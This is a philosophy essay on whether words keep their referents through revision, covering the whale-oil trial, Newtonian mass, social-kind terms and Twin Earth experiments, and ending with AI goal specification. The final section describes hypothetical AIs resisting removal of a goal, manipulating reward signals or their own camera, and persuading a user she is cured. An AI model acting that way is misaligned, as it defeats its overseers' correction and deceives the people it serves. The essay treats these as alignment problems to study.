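In December 1818 a New York jury had to decide what "fish oil" meant. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, state law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in New York, and set a penalty of $25 for each barrel they had not inspected. Samuel Judd had bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil. James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty, and Judd replied that whale oil was not fish oil.

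Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture in support. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history who testified for Judd, said that a whale is "no more a fish than a man". He added that nobody claimed otherwise any more "except politicians and lawyers". The jury found for Maurice after fifteen minutes.

In a summary of his book about the trial, the historian D. Graham Burnett (2009) describes four groups who might have been expected to know what a whale was: ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists who had learned their zoology from books, whalemen and fishermen, and merchants who dealt in whale and fish products. Each group had a plausible account that suited its work. Anyone who wanted a particular verdict could therefore try to get it by choosing the group whose account supported it, which is the selection charge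 in its simplest form.

Mitchill could meet the condition by showing that New Yorkers generally deferred to naturalists about how to classify animals. That would give even someone with no opinion about whales a reason to use the naturalists' classification. But a February 1819 newspaper report of the trial, reprinted in Cow Hampshire's *1819 New Hampshire*, is evidence against this. Its writer held that sensible people would go on counting whales as fish, whatever distinctions the learned might draw, because whales are neither beasts nor birds. Somebody who sorts animals into beasts, birds and fish can classify whales without consulting an anatomist. In his remark about politicians and lawyers, Mitchill only dismisses the people who disagreed with him.

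Maurice's side had a better argument. Merchants need to know what a law requires of them, so it makes sense to read a law about trade the way traders ordinarily use its words. This argument doesn't depend on anything about whales, and would be just as good in a case about butter or rope. It supports the verdict that the law covered whale oil, but it doesn't show that whales were fish, because a phrase can cover more than its parts suggest. Oysters are shellfish, for example, but few people would call them fish. The jurors could have agreed with everything Mitchill said about whales and still found against Judd.

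Judd asked for a new trial. By then the legislature was considering a new bill, and the judge, Recorder Richard Riker, waited to see what it would do. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker took this as implicit confirmation that the old law had covered whale oil, and he refused Judd's request.

Riker used a later event to interpret an earlier text, but the hindsight charge doesn't apply to him. He used the legislature's decision to find out what the old law had meant, and he didn't need to claim that the decision had given the law its meaning. The decision was evidence because the legislature could have acted in a way that supported the opposite reading. If it had instead passed a law adding whale oil to the list, Riker would have had a reason to conclude that the old law left it out.

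The verdict did not end the argument about whales either. Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018) reprints a letter Mitchill published in a Baltimore newspaper in May 1820. He suggested in it that a creature recently killed at sea offered an excellent opportunity to settle the question.

If the sailors of 1700 sorted animals the way the newspaper writer did, they were right to call whales fish. To show that they were wrong, we would need evidence from cases other than whales that they sorted animals by their bodies. For example, they might have refused to call a bat a bird, even though it flies, because it has fur and suckles its young. Without such evidence, the claim that whales were never fish is justified only for the naturalists' use of the word.

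### Newton's "mass"

Even in physics, where definitions are exact and theories can be tested, reference may be indeterminate. Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that some scientific terms, such as "mass", have no determinate referent. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the argument, the word as Newtonians used it did not determinately refer to either of two quantities in Einstein's physics, but partially referred to both.

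One of these quantities is a body's rest mass m (also called proper mass), which is the same however fast the body moves. The other is its relativistic mass M, which increases with its speed v:

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

Newtonians believed several things about mass, and neither quantity makes all of them true:

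| What Newtonians believed | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | true | false |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts | false | true |
| Force is mass times acceleration | false | false |

The third belief fails for rest mass, though it may look too obvious to fail. If two bodies, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, fly apart in opposite directions, each at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the rest mass of the pair is 2.5 kg, not 2 kg, because the energy of their motion counts towards it. Their relativistic masses, 1.25 kg each, do add up to 2.5 kg.

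As for the fourth, the physicist Strassler explains that relativistic mass doesn't in general leave Newton's equations unchanged, though it appeals to many people because it seems at first to do so. At the speed in the example, speeding a body up takes 1.95 times the force Newton's equations predict, but giving it the same acceleration sideways takes only 1.25 times that force. So no single number can serve as the body's mass in Newton's second law.

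*Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) holds that Newton was talking about rest mass all along. Like Einstein and most contemporary physicists, it rejects the notion of relativistic mass. On this view, physicists have discovered that Newton was wrong to think mass is additive. *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change* also holds that "mass" kept its referent, because special relativity supports the view that a body's mass is the same whether or not it is moving.

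The preference of present-day physicists doesn't meet the condition, because which quantity they find more useful is a fact about the revision and not about Newton. The point about motion is better, since Newtonians believed that mass doesn't depend on speed. But they also believed the other things in the table, and we would need a reason to give this belief priority. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, starts from the idea that mass measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, and concludes that mass increases with velocity. Newton's own definition of mass as the quantity of matter doesn't settle the question either. A quantity of matter presumably shouldn't grow when a body speeds up, which favours rest mass. But the quantity of matter in two bodies together should presumably be the sum of their separate quantities, which favours relativistic mass.

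Rivat's test doesn't obviously help, because rest mass and relativistic mass are almost equal wherever Newton's theory is accurate. For the Earth in its orbit, they differ by about five parts in a billion. Experiments can't decide between them either, since both belong to Einstein's theory and physicists can state the same predictions using either one. This is awkward for Mamin, who uses mass as a model for revisions that keep their referent. Many twentieth-century textbooks used relativistic mass, and a philosopher who read them and judged from the later standpoint would have said that Newton was referring to relativistic mass.

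Field's conclusion therefore looks right, unless someone finds an independent reason to give one of the Newtonian beliefs priority. But it does not mean that Einstein changed the subject. "A cannonball has more mass than a musket ball" was true in Newton's time whichever quantity we take "mass" to stand for, and so were most of the things Newtonians said about bodies at ordinary speeds. In R = M(U, W), where M is again the rule of reference, Newtonian use (U) and the facts about the world (W) leave two candidates for R. Physicists who now reserve "mass" for rest mass have chosen one of them, and they can say that Newton was partly talking about the same thing. But they have no grounds for saying that he meant rest mass rather than relativistic mass.

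## Whether words for social kinds refer as "water" does

Physicists agree on what rest mass and relativistic mass are, and doubt only which one Newton meant. For "parent", "race" or "marriage", the first question is whether the word refers as "water" does at all. In her original reply, Haslanger assumes that it does. On this account, samples fix which type the word refers to, and speakers can be wrong about what belonging to that type requires. Some philosophers deny that social words work this way, and experiments suggest that the account may be too simple even for "water".

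### "Water" and "parent"

Diaz-Leon accepts that Putnam was right about "water" but thinks that "parent" works differently. On Diaz-Leon's reading, speakers associate "water" with a description, roughly "the clear, drinkable stuff in rivers and lakes", which they can work out by considering what they would say about real and imaginary cases. The description fixes the referent as whatever in fact satisfies it, which chemists discovered to be H2O.

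Teachers at the schools that invite grandmothers to Parent Night give one definition of "parent" when asked and follow another when they address the invitations. This differs from the case of water, because nobody at the schools used "parent" for the hidden nature of progenitors and then learned that this nature consists in looking after a child. To find out which people the teachers mean, we need to know whom they would invite. That requires consulting speakers' judgements about cases, the old method that Haslanger wanted to make secondary. In the notation R = M(U, W), the chemists discovered something about W, whereas someone who notices whom the schools invite has discovered something about U.

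Starting from paradigms might even give the wrong answer. Most of the parents who come to mind as examples are biological parents, so Diaz-Leon thinks the type they share is probably biological. Haslanger can add guardians and adoptive parents to the list, but the obvious reason for adding them is that speakers would call them parents. Her default rule may also favour biology, since biological kinds are more objective than social ones on some conceptions of objectivity.

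Burge's arthritis patient and the teacher both have a false belief about a word they use, so the patient looks like a closer match for her. But she can discover whom she calls a parent by thinking about her own habits, and the patient can't discover how doctors use "arthritis" that way.

Diaz-Leon concludes that people switch between broader and narrower uses of "parent" and "marriage", sometimes within a single day. A father who asks about "parents" on a school form means the people who look after the child, but when he fills in a form about inherited disease, he takes the word to mean progenitors. There may be good political reasons to prefer the broad use, but they bear on the target concept, not the operative one.

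Haslanger can reply that ideology may hide from people what their practice tracks, so that reflection is not enough to discover it. Suppose an employer promotes people for "leadership" and sincerely takes it to be a trait of character. Asked about imaginary candidates, he talks about courage and judgement. Only a comparison of the people he promoted with those he passed over shows that he has been choosing tall men with deep voices. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that "leadership", when he says it, refers to height and a deep voice. It is more natural to say he is often wrong about who is a leader. Ideology can explain why speakers don't notice what they are tracking, but the defender still has to show that the word refers to it.

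### Money and marriage

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, has a different objection, which starts from how institutions come to exist. Dollar bills are money because Americans collectively accept that bills from a certain government bureau count as money. Thomasson generalises this to other institutional kinds. If K is such a kind, then

x is a K if and only if there is a set of conditions C such that people collectively accept that whatever meets C is a K, and x meets C.

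People who accept certain conditions as sufficient for being money can't be mistaken about them, because their acceptance makes the conditions sufficient. According to Thomasson, a whole community can treat whales as fish and be wrong, but a community that treats cowry shells as money can't be wrong in the same way.

Money is a problem for any account on which samples alone fix what a word refers to. On such an account, the kind exists before speakers name it, and they can name it even if everything they believe about it is false. But there is no money for them to point at until people accept some conditions for being money.

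Thomasson sets out two limits to the argument. It rules out error only about the conditions that people accept as sufficient, so a nation can be wrong in thinking that God appointed its king. It also rules out error only for the people whose acceptance sustains the institution. A foreigner can point to a pile of dollar bills and coin a word for whatever has the same institutional features, without knowing what those features are.

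Some social kinds don't depend on anyone's accepting conditions for them. Recessions and racism, for example, can exist in a country where nobody has the concept of either. Thomasson calls such kinds opaque, and calls money transparent because it can exist only where people have thoughts about money. A defender of revision can be an externalist about words for opaque kinds, since a whole society could misunderstand those kinds.

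Haslanger's definition of "woman" seems to describe an opaque kind, because it requires people to have beliefs about female bodies and about who should hold which position, but doesn't require anyone to accept that being subordinated makes someone a woman. Legal marriage is transparent, so the clerk in Texas was right in 1990 about whom the law allowed to marry. The social sense of "marriage" is harder to classify. If being married in that sense consists in having the community accept one's union as a marriage, two women whose neighbours all refused to accept theirs were not married. If it consists in sharing a home, money and the care of children in a certain way, the neighbours could all have been wrong.

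Thomasson's formula also suggests how a word could keep its referent without anyone having been mistaken. When a society gives up cowries for gold, cowries stop being money. But "money" may always have applied to whatever met the conditions in force at the time, in which case people were right to call cowries money then and are right to deny it now. "Legally married" could work the same way. The formula doesn't explain why the old and new conditions are both conditions for being *money*, though presumably the reason is that cowries and gold play the same part in trade. This account answers the charge of changing the subject, but it doesn't help someone who wants to say that earlier speakers were wrong.

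Thomasson argues that the makers of a tool can't be wholly wrong about what it is, because they must have some idea of what they are making and must largely succeed in carrying it out. The philosopher James Nelson imagined discovering that pencils are really devices with which aliens monitor human beings. Thomasson answers that the aliens would then be the makers, and there would never have been any pencils. Makers' ideas can change, however, as when hotels began to use plastic cards as keys instead of pieces of metal. Thomasson gives no rule for how much an idea can change before its products belong to a different kind, and thinks the answer depends largely on our interests.

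### Race and the causes of visible differences

"Race" fits the model of "water" better than "parent" does, because people have generally taken races to be natural. Mallon (2020), in *Structurally-Constituted Human Kinds*, sets out the argument social constructionists could use. A word for a kind of person can refer to something even if nothing fits the description ordinary speakers associate with it. It refers, roughly, to whatever causally explains the features by which speakers pick out the kind. If social practices explain those features, the word refers to something social, whatever people believed.

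The argument restores the two-part pattern that Diaz-Leon found missing from "parent". Speakers start with something like "whatever explains these differences between people", and it takes research to find out what that is. Mallon thinks the answer may include "structure", his term for the lasting material and institutional effects of past practices. A cellist is partly a product of cellos, and a race might similarly consist partly of things like the neighbourhoods that segregation left behind. He accepts that this has counterintuitive consequences.

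Much depends on which differences speakers were pointing to. Ancestry mostly explains differences in skin colour and hair, whereas a history of discrimination explains much of the difference in wealth, health and where people live. Mallon says it is hard to tell which features fix the reference of racial words, because people associate so many false beliefs with those words.

This approach also risks finding a referent for every word. People in Salem blamed witches for illnesses and the deaths of cattle. If "witch" referred to whatever caused these misfortunes, it referred to germs. To avoid this result, the description that fixes the referent has to include more than a causal role. If it includes, for example, being a person with magical powers, nothing satisfies it. Philosophers who deny that there are races think that "race" also refers to nothing, because its description includes an inborn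 nature that nobody has.

Psychologists can study whether people insist on an inborn nature. In *Structural thinking about social categories*, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo report three studies, with 281 participants in all, that document a way of thinking in which people attribute a social group's typical properties to the structure the group is placed in rather than to an inner essence. If people can think about a group this way and still regard it as the same group, they would probably be willing to give up the idea that it has an inner essence. This is only indirect evidence about "race", and it doesn't show how speakers thought in 1900.

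### Kinds with a history

Bach (2016), in *Social Categories are Natural Kinds, not Objective Types*, agrees that people can discover the nature of a social kind, but thinks Haslanger's objective types give them too little to discover. The things exactly one mile from a certain dog's nose form an objective type, and so do the balls a lottery machine selects. If we learn that one of those balls is red, we learn nothing about the others. But a chemist who studies one bar of gold learns a great deal about all gold, because the same underlying structure explains why bars of gold resemble each other.

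Members of some kinds resemble one another because they share a history. Tigers are alike because they descend from common ancestors, and performances of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" are alike because singers copied earlier singers. Bach argues that genders are kinds of this sort. On this view, socialisation makes a person a reproduction of earlier women or earlier men, and belonging to that lineage makes someone a woman or a man.

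A woman whom nobody subordinates is then still a woman, and a society without sexism could still have women. Bach compares defining women by their subordination to the mistake of an army doctor who has seen only gangrenous feet and decides that feet are gangrenous by nature.

This gives externalism about "woman" a firmer basis than similarity does. The samples are the women people already know, W supplies the lineage that connects them, and everyone could be ignorant of that lineage. It also gives a better result for the sailor who disguised herself as a man. If she was raised as a girl, she remained a woman throughout her years at sea, as the crew would say when they found out. The result for a trans woman who was raised as a boy is less clear, and seems to depend on whether learning to live as a woman later in life is a way of entering the lineage.

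The women in the sample still share anatomy as well as a lineage, so something has to determine which of these the word refers to. Bach mainly argues that ignoring a real kind causes problems. Malaria control suffered because biologists had not properly distinguished the species of mosquito that might carry the disease, and he thinks campaigners who misclassify people risk similar failures. This gives social scientists a good reason to study the lineage, but it doesn't show that ordinary speakers were already referring to it, just as the needs of malaria control don't show what villagers meant by "mosquito".

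Bach doesn't think every social word stands for a historical kind. He allows that "incomplete", the provisional grade, probably doesn't, and that values may properly help decide how to define it. *Real Kinds in Real Time* develops this point by separating three questions: which kinds of people exist now, how those kinds should change, and which new ones we should create. Theorists have different amounts of freedom in answering them. A philosopher who says her definition describes the existing referent is answering the first question, so she can't claim the freedom she would have in answering the third.

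### Experiments on Twin Earth

Putnam expected his readers to agree that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested whether people agree. They recruited 600 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read one story, about water, gold or tigers. In some stories, the thing on Twin Earth looked and behaved like the familiar one but had a different inner make-up. In others, it also looked different.

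Participants then chose one of three statements. For water, the options were that the liquid is water, that it is not water, or that there is a sense in which it is water but ultimately also a sense in which it is "not truly water at all". The table gives the percentage who chose each.

| Thing on Twin Earth | Is one | Is not one | Is one in one sense but not in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like water | 21 | 25 | 54 |
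| Looks like gold | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Looks like a tiger | 21 | 37 | 42 |
| Does not look like water | 4 | 81 | 15 |
| Does not look like gold | 11 | 69 | 19 |
| Does not look like a tiger | 0 | 75 | 25 |

Only a quarter of the participants who read about a liquid that looked like water gave Putnam's answer. Even fewer, 21 per cent, said that the liquid simply was water, the answer implied by the older view that "water" applies to anything that fits the everyday description. The third statement seems to have appealed mainly to people who saw a real conflict between appearance and make-up, rather than to anyone who was undecided, since few people chose it when the liquid didn't look like water.

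In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the third statement separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the thing had the familiar appearance, the average was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it is not truly". Both are above the midpoint of 4, though the second only slightly. A substantial number of participants agreed with both halves, so the averages don't come only from a mixture of people who each accepted just one.

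Tobia and colleagues conclude that people probably have two standards for being water, one based on appearance and the other on inner make-up. They predicted that the setting would influence which one people use. For example, a chemist who asks for a 12-millilitre sample of water cares about its make-up, while a mother who tells her child not to play in the water doesn't. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon defend a similar view about words. They hold that a natural-kind term refers sometimes by its causal history and sometimes by a description, depending on the conversation.

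Other experiments suggest a single standard that combines the two. Haukioja and colleagues ran three experiments on natural-kind terms (*Reports from Twin Earth*, 2019) and found that ordinary speakers treat both appearance and underlying nature as central. Speakers were also more willing to apply a word to a new sample the more closely it resembled the familiar ones.

The difference between these two accounts matters for revision. If "fish" has one standard for looks and habitat and another for anatomy, a sailor in 1700 who called whales fish may have been right in one sense and wrong in the other. A zoologist who says that whales were never fish is right only in the anatomical sense. To show that the referent stayed the same, a defender must then apply the test M(U₁, W) = M(U₂, W) using the same standard for the sailor's word and the zoologist's. If there is a single graded standard, whales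 were always poor examples of fish, and there may be no definite answer to whether the sailor was wrong.

"Parent" might also have two senses of this kind. Many people would probably say that a man who left before his daughter was born is her parent in one sense, but that ultimately he isn't truly a parent. If so, neither the biological account nor the social one gives the word's only meaning, and a philosopher who offers the social account has to show that the question was about parents in the social sense.

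### Testing social words

Most of this evidence concerns water, gold and animals. Genone and Lombrozo come closer to social words in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012). In two experiments, they compared natural kinds with nominal kinds, such as bachelors, whose members are supposed to share only a definition. They found that both descriptions and causal history influenced people's judgements about what a concept refers to, with no reliable difference between the two kinds. The same individuals relied on both factors, so the results aren't due to some people always going by descriptions and others always going by history.

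This is some evidence against a sharp division between "water" and words like "parent", but it doesn't show that Haslanger's extension is right. If descriptions matter for both sorts of word, then speakers' own definitions matter more than objective type externalism allows. Also, two experiments that found no difference don't establish that there is none, and many social kinds, such as recessions, are not nominal kinds anyway.

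De Brabanter and Leclercq (2020), in *Empirical investigation of indexical externalism about “social-kind” terms*, describe a survey that directly tests whether Putnam's view about "water", which they call indexical externalism, also holds for social words. The survey examines what would make speakers take back a classification. Different groups of participants receive information that draws their attention to how the community uses the word, to what current experts say, or to the world itself. In the last condition, participants read that future scientific discoveries have excluded some things to which people now apply the word. If they then revise their earlier classification, this suggests that they let the nature of the thing determine what the word means.

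*Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism*, an earlier description of the project, proposes comparing "summer", "contract" and "rape" with "bird". The comparison is well chosen, because a claim that earlier speakers were wrong about rape within marriage depends on whether they used "rape" somewhat as they used "bird". Both descriptions present the survey as work in progress and report no results, so they don't yet support either side.

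The results may be hard to interpret, because people can defer to experts for different reasons. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, distinguish three kinds of deference. A speaker may rely on an expert definition, as Burge's patient does with "arthritis", or on the community's usage, as most of us do with "game". In the third kind, as with "water", she relies on the thing itself and trusts experts only because they are best placed to find out what it is. Someone who stops calling an agreement a contract after hearing from experts might be accepting lawyers' definition of "contract" or a discovery about contracts.

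Asking participants about the past could show whether they treat the news as a discovery or a decision. Those who say that the agreement *never was* a contract are treating it as a discovery, while those who say the agreement has stopped being one are treating it as a decision, as many people did when astronomers reclassified Pluto. The same question would help with "marriage" and "parent", and it is close to what defenders and critics of the reply disagree about.

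### What speakers' judgements are evidence of

Even a large and careful survey would not settle what a word refers to. On Putnam's view, a speaker in 1750 could have applied "water" to the wrong liquid, so people's use of a word for something doesn't prove that the word refers to it. Tobia and colleagues report a study in which the psychologist Barbara Malt found that people estimate tea to be 91 per cent H2O and salt water only 83 per cent, although we call only the salt water "water". This tells us a good deal about how people classify liquids, but a theory of reference needs further argument.

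Twin Earth stories may also be a poor way to test how words refer, because people have no practice applying "tiger" to animals from another planet. Questions about social words could use more ordinary cases, such as whether to call a stepfather a parent, which people have plenty of practice deciding.

Speakers' judgements still matter, because externalists rely on them too. Burge and Putnam, for example, appeal to the corrections that speakers accept. De Brabanter and Leclercq therefore say that a theory of what fixes meaning must take some account of speakers' attitudes, although these are usually unconscious and may conflict with the theory. In terms of R = M(U, W), a survey measures part of U. It can also provide evidence against a proposed rule M if the rule requires speakers to defer in ways they don't. It can't reveal W, so nobody could have discovered that water is H2O by surveying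 speakers.

Surveys of this sort can satisfy the condition that the grounds for a claim about reference must not depend on the favoured revision. Researchers can ask people what they would take back without telling them which definition of "marriage" is at stake, and both sides can accept the answers. But a survey done today measures current use. Someone who says that "rape" already covered rape within marriage in 1950 needs evidence from that time. Letters in which wives used the word for what their husbands had done would help, especially if readers objected by saying that the law allowed the act rather than that the word was wrong.

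## AI goals that point to things instead of describing them

Philosophers who ask whether a word kept its referent are usually asking about past uses, such as those in letters from 1950 or by sailors in 1700, but an AI designer has to ask in advance. She states the system's goal in today's terms and wants the system to keep pursuing the same thing even if it later describes the world in terms she has never heard of.

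### A goal written for an old model

An agent plans with a model of the world, often called its ontology, which lists the states the world can be in. Its designers write the goal in that model's terms, usually as a utility function, which gives each state a number for how desirable it is. If the agent learns more and replaces the model with one that lacks those terms, the utility function gives no numbers for the new states, and the agent can't compare its plans. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis.

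In one of his examples, an agent trained in classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, its new model may not include them.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximises the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc objects that people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

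He proposes to translate the goal instead. Both the old model and the new one have a finite number of states, and each gives probabilities for what will happen, and what the agent will sense, after each action. A map φ gives, for each new state n, the probability that it corresponds to each old state o. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

U₁(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U₀(o), summed over the old states o.

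De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map, from the old states to the new ones. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensations. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

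De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five places. The table shows the best map the program found in ten runs, and what happens to de Blanc's goal and to a second goal, added here for illustration, under which the four old places are worth 0, 10, 20 and 30.

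| New place | Corresponding old place | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility on the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 30 |

These numbers look sensible, though the models match only roughly in the middle. An agent that moves right from place 3 always arrives at place 4. If we work out the same move through the old model, using de Blanc's maps, the agent has only about a 36 per cent chance of arriving at place 4 and about a 50 per cent chance of arriving at place 5. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

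The method also translates a description regardless of what the goal was about. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to wait in the fourth place from the left, beside a charging socket, and wrote "the right end" because they too thought there were four places. The map sends the agent to place 5, where it runs out of power one step from the socket. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the designers' reason for choosing the right end can't affect it. In the notation R = M(U, W), this resembles the description view of reference.

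### Programmers' statements as evidence

Ten years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a way for an AI's goals to be about things outside the system. He used "Friendliness" for whatever a well-designed AI should aim at, and compared three ways an AI might represent that aim.

An AI that aims to satisfy whatever its concept of Friendliness contains could succeed by replacing the contents with something easier to satisfy. If it aimed instead at a fixed description, such as fulfilling people's requests without overriding their wishes, it would have no reason to tamper with the description, but it would have a reason to stop anyone else from improving it. For example, if it has three goals and the programmers want to remove one, it will predict that it will fulfil all three of its present goals if it refuses and only two if it agrees.

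Yudkowsky preferred an AI that aims at something external, even though the AI's current description of it is only approximate. He called this external reference semantics. Such an AI treats what the programmers say about Friendliness as evidence about it rather than as its definition.

He illustrated this with 100,000 possible worlds. In 90,000 of them a certain action is Friendly, and in 72,000 of those the programmers say so. In the other 10,000 it is not Friendly, but in 100 of them the programmers mistakenly say that it is. If the AI hears them call the action Friendly, the probability that they are right is

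72,000 / (72,000 + 100) = 99.86 per cent,

up from 90 per cent. If they say the action is *un*Friendly, the probability that it is rises from 10 per cent to 99.90. Even silence tells the AI something. Programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions, so if they say nothing, the probability that the action is Friendly rises to 95.24 per cent.

This uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to accept correction. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right. Yudkowsky multiplies these to get an 81 per cent chance that the plan achieves the real goal. This is a minimum, because a plan might achieve the real goal even if the description is wrong. An AI that kept the programmers from telling it more would be less likely to raise that chance.

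Yudkowsky's AI treats its description of Friendliness the way Putnam's speaker treats "this is water", as a claim to withdraw if it turns out to be false. It relies on the programmers only because they are well placed to know about Friendliness itself, much as most of us rely on chemists about water. But an AI may have no access to Friendliness except through what the programmers type, whereas chemists can examine water directly.

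Yudkowsky warned that unless the designers are very careful, the supposed goals will turn out to be proxies for whatever signals can change them. If the AI's estimate goes up whenever someone types "X is Friendly", its real goal may just be to get those words typed. He added that a number in the system isn't a probability just because someone calls it one.

The AI also learns that the programmers are reliable from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky accepted that this is circular but did not think the circularity was fatal, since there is nothing wrong with believing a true statement. That is correct, but unreliable programmers would tell their AI the same thing.

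### Diamonds

Friendliness is hard to describe, so *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses a goal that looks much easier. The problem is to specify an agent that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. Diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the designers seem to need only a way to count such atoms.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives two reasons why this might not work. The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since physicists could still discover that quarks are made of something smaller. Even if the designers do know, they may not know how to find diamonds in the agent's model, which may have a format nobody has seen before.

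*Ontology identification* describes programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build an agent that represents each carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, and tell it to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. The agent then gets the results of nuclear physics experiments. Common sense suggests that it should identify carbon atoms with atoms whose nuclei have six protons, and carry on. The article calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has a formula for it.

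An agent that can only consider universes made of basic atoms might decide that the best explanation of the experiments is that it lives in such a universe, alongside a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to its camera. It would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation, and what it did to our universe would hardly matter to it.

Even a sensible agent will have to decide what counts as carbon. Carbon-14, for example, forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The article compares this to asking whether chimpanzees count as persons once we know which mental abilities they share with us, and concludes that rebinding a goal can involve a value judgement.

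An externalist might reply that the programmers can point to a real diamond and let its actual makeup determine what counts as diamond. This helps up to a point. About one carbon atom in ninety is carbon-13, which has an extra neutron, so any diamond they point to will contain more than one isotope. If the goal concerns whatever that stone is made of, "six protons" is a better account than "six protons and six neutrons". But carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of a diamond made from it would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Whether such a diamond should count may depend on what the programmers wanted diamonds for, which the sample doesn't show.

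The article also suggests that the agent could look for the *causes* of pictures of diamonds. This resembles Kripke's account of names. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the lamp, the camera and the jeweller, so the agent still needs to know which of them is the diamond. (It also can't just aim at the pictures, because then it could succeed by putting one in front of its own camera.)

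If the agent is unsure, it could ask its programmers, but it has to find them in its new model first. If its old model defined programmers as things made of basic carbon atoms, it will have the same trouble finding them as finding the diamonds.

### Going on valuing heat

People face a similar problem when they learn that something they value is made of parts. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some conclude that heat doesn't exist, only particles bumping into one another, and despair. Others say that the moving particles *are* the heat and go on valuing it as before.

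Arbital recommends the second reaction as a default. When something turns out to consist of certain parts, we should feel the same way about those parts, in that arrangement, as we felt about the whole. This is harder if people had valued the heat of chilli peppers along with the heat of fires, because they would then have to decide whether to keep valuing both or only one.

The essay presents this as advice about what to value, not as a theory of what "heat" meant. An externalist would claim that "heat" referred to the motion of particles all along. Someone could accept that claim and still lose interest in heat after learning what it is.

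Arbital also considers whether its advice is circular. Someone who no longer cares about heat at all is as consistent as someone who still does, so consistency is no reason to become one rather than the other. The essay therefore appeals to the intuitions of undecided people. That is a reasonable way to persuade humans, but an AI will have such intuitions only if its designers or its training supplied them.

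### The pointers problem

Unlike heat, some things people value may not correspond to anything in the world. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, raised this worry and called the general difficulty the pointers problem. Abram Demski examines the problem in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*.

Wentworth's main claim is that human values are a function of latent variables in human models of the world. A latent variable is something we don't observe directly but that a model posits to explain what we do observe. For example, we want our friends to *be* happy, not just to smile when we are looking. An AI whose goal is to help us may have a more accurate model without these variables. Using our model would make its predictions worse, but it may be unable to represent what we want in its own.

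Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as poor sleep and low mood, but many psychologists think it is a cluster of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might understand each problem and the links between them, yet have nothing in its model that corresponds to depression. It would then have to work out what counts as curing depression.

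Wentworth suggested treating the person's model and the machine's model as two languages and looking for the most faithful translation. De Blanc had treated an agent's old and new models in much the same way. Demski calls this approach "close but not quite right". There may be no good translation, in which case he would like the AI to fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. He also doubts that the person being helped has much reason to want a translation.

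On Demski's view, she wants the AI's estimates to follow the truth about depression, as she would judge it. She might trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize for work on depression more than she trusts herself, even if she can't follow the psychiatrist's theory. If the estimates only had to match her own opinion, the AI could succeed by convincing her that she had been cured.

This fits externalism better than translation does, because it lets a person be wrong about depression and still be talking about it. But it relies on her judgement of what a better account of depression would be, and she may have no such judgement. Demski imagines someone whose whole morality rests on keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy. If she learned there were no ghosts, she might keep her values and drop the explanation, keep only the values that had never depended on ghosts, or try to work out which values she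 would have had anyway. At present she wouldn't trust herself to choose between these. An AI can't help her by finding what "ghost" refers to if it refers to nothing.

### Training examples as paradigms

Designers today usually train a system on examples instead of writing out its utility function. The examples play the same role as paradigm cases in Haslanger's account of social words, and both leave open which of their shared types is the relevant one.

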